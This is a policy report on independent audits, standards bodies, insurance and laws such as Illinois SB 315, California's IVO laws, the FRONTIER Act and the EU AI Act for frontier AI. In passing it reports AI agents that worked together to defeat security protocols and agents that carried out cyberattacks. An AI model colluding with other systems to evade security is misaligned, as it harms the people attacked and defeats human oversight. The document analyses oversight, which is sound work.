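Standards that deal more directly with models are still at an early stage. NIST is drafting a proposal for a standard on AI testing, but has said the draft won't prescribe particular methods, because the field is changing too fast. In April 2026, an IEEE working group approved a first draft of a method for scoring how trustworthy an AI system is, covering robustness, safety, fairness, privacy and other qualities. Such scores could help ordinary buyers, but they would be risky for frontier models if a good score on privacy could make up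 for a bad score on biological weapons risk.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in an essay on July 14, 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes rules, enforces them and licenses the people who sell securities.

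The standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis would create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Developers would at first share new models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed in broad terms, and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

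Three days after the essay, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The accord the companies signed in September was much looser, since it encourages each company to find its own auditor.

A true AI equivalent of FINRA would fill all three roles in the chain. But FINRA's leverage comes from a statute that, with narrow exceptions, requires brokerages dealing with the public to be members, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. A developer that left Hassabis's body during the voluntary phase would lose only goodwill. The 30 days would improve on SecureBio's four, but only as long as developers chose to grant them.

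A slowdown would be even harder to arrange without legal backing, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. The companies would therefore want some form of government authority before they tried it. Dario Amodei, by contrast, wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Even FINRA's powers don't ensure that firms turn away people with bad records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's records to follow American financial advisers over about a decade. Roughly 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, even though any employer could look up their records.

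### How a fire-safety mark got its force

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with fire insurers. In 1893 they worried about the electric lighting at the Chicago world's fair and used an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it. Merrill opened a testing laboratory the next year with support from the insurers, who had reason to fund it because they paid for fire damage.

Insurers could charge more for a building with untested equipment, or decline to cover it. Cities and states added to the pressure by writing the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, into their laws. The code requires a local inspector to approve equipment, and inspectors generally accept products that a laboratory such as UL has listed. A builder who installs unlisted equipment may have to remove it. UL also visits factories without warning to check that products still match the sample it tested.

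The number of fires the mark has prevented is hard to estimate, because wiring and building methods improved over the same period. There is better evidence that the chain can work quickly. In the winter of 2015–16, the batteries in self-balancing scooters, or hoverboards, began to catch fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission counted 52 such fires in under three months, and large retailers stopped selling many models. UL published a standard for the scooters' electrical systems early in 2016. Within weeks, the commission warned manufacturers and sellers that it would treat scooters that did not meet the standard as hazardous and might seize them or seek a recall.

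The episode took a few months, fast enough to be useful for AI. However, UL already had decades of experience with batteries and chargers and a laboratory ready to test them. The retailers could also stop selling hoverboards fairly easily, while a hospital or software company that has built its work around one AI model would find it much harder to give that model up.

Insurers have sometimes carried out inspections themselves. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV testing organisations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends following this example, but before the first AI disaster.

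### Nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each site watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and tells its managers what to fix. The grades are confidential, but INPO has presented them to the industry's chief executives as a group, which puts pressure on those whose plants rank low.

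Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. American law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's own liability insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial stake in how well the others run their plants, a dependence reflected in the title of Rees's (1994) history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

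Safety figures improved a great deal after INPO began. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the shutdown figures don't show how much, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the operators gained experience.

INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but the company acted on the criticism only after the commission closed the plant. The commission ordered the shutdown in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the two top executives soon left. Peer inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.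 The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the commission had caught it.

An AI equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have some advantages. There are few frontier developers, their staff understand each other's systems, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. But nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and little reason to hide good maintenance routines from one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. OpenAI is very unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks watching its researchers. A neutral body such as METR could do the inspecting, but it would lack some of the expertise and peer pressure that make INPO effective.

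### A code without sanctions

Responsible Care is an example of a standard that an industry wrote for itself and at first did not enforce. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes. Initially, members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check them, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

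*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the codes reduced pollution. It used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then worked out how much pollution would be normal for each facility's size and type. A firm's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, so a large chemical works didn't score badly just because of its size.

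Members tended to pollute more than other firms to begin with, and King and Lenox found that they also improved more slowly after the programme began. They suggest that some firms used membership as cover. The higher initial pollution alone would not count against the programme, since the firms with the most to fix might have joined to fix it.

Firms chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data don't show. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this, and its result was even worse. It estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants, while pollution across all the plants in the data fell by about 4% a year.

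*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 69%. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If that is right, an AI code without sanctions might do quite well at preventing leaks of a developer's own models, which the developer already badly wants to avoid, but less well at preventing harm to people outside the company.

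Responsible Care later required certification by outside auditors. Its early results are still a warning about codes like AEF-1 and the Paris pledge, which also lack sanctions, although AEF-1 at least makes shortfalls public. They also show the value of measuring a standard's effects instead of counting its adopters. NIST has outlined a possible way to test whether an AI standard meets goals such as reducing harm.

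### Would an insurer turn a developer away?

An insurer could influence AI developers as fire insurers influenced builders, by charging less for an examined model or refusing to cover an unexamined one. Many insurers have instead tried to avoid covering AI risks altogether. Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms that many American insurers use, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities.

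These exclusions show that insurers take the risk seriously, but they give developers little reason to seek an examination. A fire insurer that refused to cover any building with electricity would not have made electrical goods safer. To reward good conduct, an insurer needs a test that can tell careful companies from careless ones. Insurers usually learn to do this from past claims, but there are few for frontier AI. Insurance also depends on most customers not having a claim in the same year, and insurers fear that one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once.

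A bank that loses its cover for AI mistakes because of these exclusions may ask its supplier to accept the liability, or at least to prove that somebody competent has examined the product. How much liability the supplier faces depends largely on the law.

The AI Underwriting Company is among the companies trying to build the missing test. It has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and ties its certificate to insurance. The Decoder reported that the company is also one of AVERI's funders, so it evidently expects to benefit from better auditing. AIUC-1 is mainly for businesses that sell AI agents to other businesses. This is a promising market for insurance because the typical loss, such as a wrong refund to a customer, is modest and can be insured in the ordinary way.

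Catastrophes are different, because an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Suppose a developer with a $300 million policy has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $1 million audit would halve that chance.

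| | Everybody | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $100 billion | $300 million |
| Expected loss per year without the audit | $100 million | $300,000 |
| Expected saving per year from the audit | $50 million | $150,000 |

The audit's value to the world is 50 times its cost, but its value to the insurer is only 15% of its cost, so the risk of catastrophe alone would not lead the insurer to require it. Insurance may therefore do most to reduce smaller, more frequent harms, while many of the reasons for examining frontier models concern rare, enormous ones. In the nuclear industry, a law partly solves this problem by making all operators share the cost of a bad accident, but AI has no such law.

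### What buyers could demand

Large customers can set their own certification requirements without waiting for an insurer. The American government already does this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP. Federal agencies generally use only cloud services that have passed a security review, which normally includes an assessment by an accredited outside firm. The process is slow and expensive, but cloud companies go through it to win federal contracts.

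A government could write something similar into its AI contracts. AEF-1 would be a reasonable place to start, since a buyer could require that an outside evaluator had at least 20 business days with the model and was free to publish its main conclusions. The countries that signed the September statement have called for mandatory testing of AI, but they can already refuse to buy untested models. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that a coalition of mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to push the largest developers to follow the statement. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has its own.

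Whether a developer gives in to a coalition of buyers depends on how much their demand would cost it. Suppose a developer has sales of $20 billion a year, and governments that account for 3% of them, or $600 million, threaten to stop buying. The developer would clearly pay a few million dollars for an audit to keep those sales. But if it releases four models a year, and waiting a month before each release costs it $200 million, the delays would cost $800 million a year and it would rather lose the contracts. The coalition would need to account for more than 4% of sales to make it wait. Buyers with modest leverage could therefore probably get a developer to accept an audit, but they would struggle to get enough time for a good one.

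A buyer's threat to reject models that don't meet a standard is also believable only if at least one leading developer meets it. Otherwise the buyer would have to do without the best models, and few ministries or banks will want to. Once one developer qualifies, its customers lose little by insisting on the standard, and its rivals have a reason to catch up. Anthropic, which has given METR the widest access, could probably meet an access standard soonest. It would then benefit whenever a buyer adopted one, and its rivals would have reason to distrust a standard it had helped to write.

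## Independent audits required by law

A legislature can require every large developer to undergo an audit, including those that no customer or insurer has persuaded to do so voluntarily. How much the public benefits depends on what the law requires the auditor to assess.

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards behind it keep the risk low enough. For example, if a kettle maker's own rules allow the handle to reach 90°C, an auditor who checks only compliance will find nothing wrong with a kettle that burns people, but one who assesses adequacy will object to the rules.

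Compliance audits are still useful, and one might well have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. But they are hardest to pass for developers that promise a lot. A promise to test "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every model for a month. A company can also rewrite a promise that it expects to break. An adequacy assessment avoids these problems, but the auditor needs a standard of acceptable risk and tests good enough to apply it.

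| Measure | What the examiner judges | Can a developer refuse? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act and with the developer's own framework | Not if it is large | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compliance with state law or, for some auditors, the risks themselves | Yes | Law since September 2026; state agencies have to set up both schemes |
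| California's November report | Whether developers meet standards set by the state | No, if the legislature adopts it | Recommendations only |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | No, if Congress passes it | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | No, if Congress passes it | Bill in the House of Representatives |
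| EU AI Act and code of practice | The risks of a particular model | Sometimes | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. A legal summary on Mondaq calls it the first law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Mondaq summary interprets the act as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer has its offices.

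From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent, which includes experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have much freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

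The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the model's files. The act doesn't set a minimum for any of the ten, so a developer could write that it will withhold a model only if tests show the model giving a complete beginner a working recipe for a biological weapon. The auditor would have to check that the developer ran the tests and followed the rule, but not whether the rule was adequate. Mondaq describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations, which makes them sound broader than the act requires.

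The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. A determined auditor could use this requirement to report that a safety team had no power to delay a launch.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The access clause doesn't expressly mention interviewing staff or testing the models, so a reluctant developer might dispute the auditor's right to do either.

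Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also have a right only to the redacted copy, from which the developer can remove trade secrets. If developers cut as much as Anthropic did from METR's November review, Illinois officials could receive a conclusion with little to support it.

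*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators amended the audit clause to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq. Support from the companies suggests that they don't expect the audits to harm them much, though it doesn't make the act weak.

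The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first report may not appear until well into 2028 or later. Developers will probably have replaced their current models several times by then.

### California's auditors have no guaranteed customers

California could have been the first to require independent audits by law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required them from 2030. Amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents removed that requirement. Large developers in California must therefore write, implement and publish a framework, but they don't have to let an outsider check whether they follow it.

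In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that deal with the auditors instead. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The bill began as a scheme to enrol auditors and set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Such rules will matter much more if California later passes a law requiring frontier developers to have audits.

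SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that California's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The bill's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to set the application requirements and the criteria for designation. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but, as in Illinois, the fee can't depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for example after a conflict of interest, a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

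The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. The state will be able to tell buyers which examiners it considers competent, but it will not give those examiners any work. Insurers and hospitals now have no such list, so it could still help those that want an outside opinion on a model.

The meaning of an IVO's favourable opinion is less clear. An earlier draft would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one for safety. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the IVOs in that draft as "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond the minimum. The final law dropped the commission. The agency will consider existing standards when it chooses IVOs, but each IVO uses its own methods, so two of them could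 reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

Later in September, Newsom decided the timetable was too slow. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to AI agents that had worked together to defeat security protocols. Newsom told state agencies to fast-track both laws, so the 2028 deadline in SB 813 is now a backstop. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits. A governor can't use an executive order to impose an audit duty that the legislature left out.

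### What an audit does to a lawsuit

A law can reward developers for agreeing to an examination without requiring one, and SB 813 originally offered a very large reward. The first AI version of the bill proposed certification in the full sense, in which private bodies approved by the attorney general would certify AI models and could withdraw the certificate from a model that no longer met their requirements. A developer sued for injury or property damage could then use the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's case is otherwise sound.

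Legislators first weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Later drafts removed both the presumption and the certificates. The final law provides only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

Suppose criminals use a model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for $50 million, with a 60% chance of proving that the developer was careless. The developer's expected loss is $30 million. A certificate that gave a complete defence would save the developer the full $30 million. If the certificate instead created a presumption of reasonable care that halved the hospital's chances, it would be worth $15 million. If a good audit only impressed the jury a little and cut the hospital's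 chances to 55%, it would be worth $2.5 million.

The early drafts might therefore have led many developers to seek certification without any legal duty. But developers would have been paying for protection from lawsuits, which a lenient certifier could provide as well as a strict one. If a certifier had wrongly passed a model, the hospital would have had to pay for the damage itself. The final version gives developers much less reason to volunteer, but a bad audit also does less harm to people who rely on the courts.

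An audit can also count against the developer. If the auditor had warned about the weakness that the criminals used, and the developer had ignored the warning, the hospital's lawyers would want to show the jury the report. Some developers may prefer not to commission such a report. Liability is now a more immediate concern because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

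### What California may require next

Newsom's executive order also convened four outside experts to advise on stronger laws. The governor released the resulting Government Operations Agency report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendation is that the state set baseline standards and that companies be required to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would answer the main objection to the Illinois audit, because the developer would no longer write the rules that the auditor applies.

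According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials might assign examiners to developers, that a surcharge on audit fees could pay for public computing, and that the state should have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

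It is unclear which companies the standards would cover. The governor's announcement refers to standards for all AI companies, while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A rule that made sense for OpenAI could easily ruin a start-up with ten employees. The standards also don't exist yet, and they would have to be much more precise than anything now in force for two IVOs to reach the same verdict.

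These recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. California dropped audits from one bill and made them optional in another within about a year, so the legislature could cut the recommendations back considerably.

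### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Illinois, and would place more requirements on larger developers.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Outside examination |
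|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None required |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

A developer must meet both conditions to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research, but sold almost nothing, would therefore need no audit, however dangerous the model was. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, that model could fall outside the act until Congress amended it.

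The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, with two improvements. The auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were demanding, compliance would mean much more, because a developer could no longer pass the audit by following a weak framework.

Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment from an IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The IVO would then assess the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that only the developer's staff use.

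Suppose an IVO concludes that a developer's monitoring of its internal agents is inadequate, and on March 1 reports this to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. By March 15 the developer must tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do in response. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31 the developer must send the under secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish the original report with any permitted redactions. The IVO must report again within six months.

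The IVO has seven days to report new information that undermines an earlier favourable finding. This is a sensible way to deal with outdated findings because it doesn't rely on the developer to announce changes. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check that another examiner can reproduce a finding. METR has no such legal backing when OpenAI doesn't want it to verify a fix.

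The developer would have to respond to the IVO's advice, but it isn't clear that it would have to follow it. The bill's daily fines apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or missing a reporting deadline, but not to inadequate safeguards themselves. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. Without strong regulations, a developer could accept a damning assessment, reply on time with a weak plan, publish both and continue as before. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

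The standard that the IVO would apply is also doubtful. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. Read literally, the test would allow any annual chance of catastrophe below 5%. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 40%, which few people would call acceptable. The test would also allow the most profitable models to be the most dangerous.

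The test would also require examiners to estimate things they know little about. A specialist in cyberattacks may know how hard a safeguard is to break, but has no special knowledge of how much a model will add to the economy. The Commerce Department could reduce the problem by setting stricter minimum requirements for assessments, though it couldn't easily replace a definition that Congress had written into the act.

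The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. There is a case for some protection, because METR or SecureBio could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work without it. But this protection is broad enough to cover gross carelessness, which would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a bad examination.

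### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. The bill would probably end the Illinois audits, and California couldn't require examination by IVOs. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they regulate auditors rather than developers.

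Illinois can recognise a federal law if its audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that complies with the recognised law will then count as complying with the Illinois act. Companies have a fair complaint about having to satisfy fifty different audit laws, and Congress could use this provision to avoid most duplicate audits without abolishing the Illinois audit requirement.

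Another problem is that the ban on state laws would presumably take effect on enactment, since the bill gives no later date, but the federal audits would start later. Compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, and the IVOs' adequacy assessments a year after the first licensed IVO had room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the Illinois duty due to begin in January 2028 would not take effect, the federal compliance audits would start in March 2028, and adequacy assessments would probably not be compulsory before 2029. State attorneys general could at least sue under the federal act if they opted in.

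### Regulatory markets

The IVO scheme resembles one proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who later served on Newsom's panel of experts, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* argues that governments lack the technical staff to write good rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough, while companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. It proposes that the government decide what result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that show they can achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the result, and the government would check their work and revoke the licences of those that fail.

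This works best when the government can measure the result. If the goal were to limit deaths from self-driving cars, officials could count crashes and soon see which regulator's clients had too many. AI catastrophes are supposed to be extremely rare. A regulator that left its clients with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A regulator that cut the annual risk to 0.1% would have a 99% chance. After a decade, the government would most likely have seen no catastrophes under either regulator and couldn't tell which was better. It would have to inspect their methods, which would require much of the expertise it was trying to do without.

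Competition could also lower standards, because developers who choose their own regulator may choose the one that gives them the least trouble, as some websites seem to have done with TRUSTe's seal. Hadfield and Clark recognise that companies might capture the private regulators, and rely on government oversight to prevent it. Capture is harder to prevent in a market of perhaps half a dozen very large developers, because an IVO could depend on one of them for most of its income and might close if it lost that client.

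*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of such a market to study how a government should reward the regulators. In the model, if the government pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave when regulators are watching closely. The regulators then catch nothing, earn nothing and stop investing in better methods. The model's results are better when the government pays regulators routinely and withholds the reward if they miss something they should have found.

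Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to follow its advice. This gives IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses. The incentive depends on someone finding what an IVO missed before it causes a disaster, so the under secretary's power to order repeat assessments may be one of the most important parts of the bill.

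### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois, poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The act doesn't require an outside evaluator.

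Developers can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the law. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if they can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

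Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but they could exempt many models from the rule. Developers often release models as modest improvements on earlier ones, so they will often be able to argue that the new model is no more dangerous. Few evaluators are also available to appoint. A developer that offered poor access and little time might receive no suitable applications and then qualify for the second exception, unless the Commission looked closely at the offer.

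The external evaluators examine the model's risks, so their work gives more information about safety than a compliance audit would, but they don't have to issue a pass or a fail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the act, but it can try to satisfy the Commission in some other way, possibly without any external evaluation.

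The Commission can also examine a model itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and, if these aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts for the evaluation, and may require access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other means, including its source code. Unlike any voluntary examiner, these experts would have a client that can fine the developer for refusing access. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

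Under the European code, most important new models should undergo external tests, but the exceptions are generous. The Commission's own evaluations are harder to refuse, though it carries them out only when it chooses.

### Are the fines large enough?

The maximum penalties look very different when compared with a developer's daily revenue, which is about $110 million at an annual rate of $40 billion.

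| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the developer needs to take in that amount |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 3 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The Illinois law works mainly by making a refusal to be audited unlawful and public. The first fine alone might not deter a company, because by Brundage and colleagues' estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much, and it would also take up staff time. But few large companies would openly refuse an audit, because the attorney general would sue, the press would report it and customers would wonder what the company was hiding.

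The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day is easily large enough to make this developer hire an auditor, even though it is less than 1% of the developer's revenue. Refusing for a year could cost $365 million, far more than the few million that even a thorough audit should cost. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

Getting the developer to act on the findings is much harder. Suppose a new model would add 10% to revenue, or $11 million a day, and an IVO recommends spending 60 days on better safeguards before release. Waiting would cost the developer about $660 million in lost sales. Even if regulations made the advice binding and the daily fine applied, ignoring it for 60 days would cost $60 million, so a developer that cared only about money would release the model and pay the fine.

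The European limit is higher and rises with the developer's revenue, while the American amounts are fixed. If the developer's revenue doubled to $80 billion, the maximum EU fine would rise to $2.4 billion, while the largest single fine for skipping an Illinois audit would equal about 20 minutes of sales. However, the Commission can impose the full EU fine only for a breach of the act, and a developer that skipped an external evaluation could argue that it had met its duties by other means.

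## Approval required before release

A developer that earns an extra $11 million a day from a new model can ignore an examiner and pay a fine of $1 million a day. Pre-release approval is meant to remove that option by letting the regulator block the sale. The developer then has a reason to produce good evidence quickly, because it can't sell the model to customers until the regulator approves it.

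By contrast, a product usually stays on sale during an audit. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that an earlier draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. The two arrangements differ most when the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, because an audited model then stays on the market, while an agency with a veto can keep it off.

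### What an approval rule has to settle

The law must specify which models require approval. A threshold based on computing power is convenient because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would match the risk better, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it has them.

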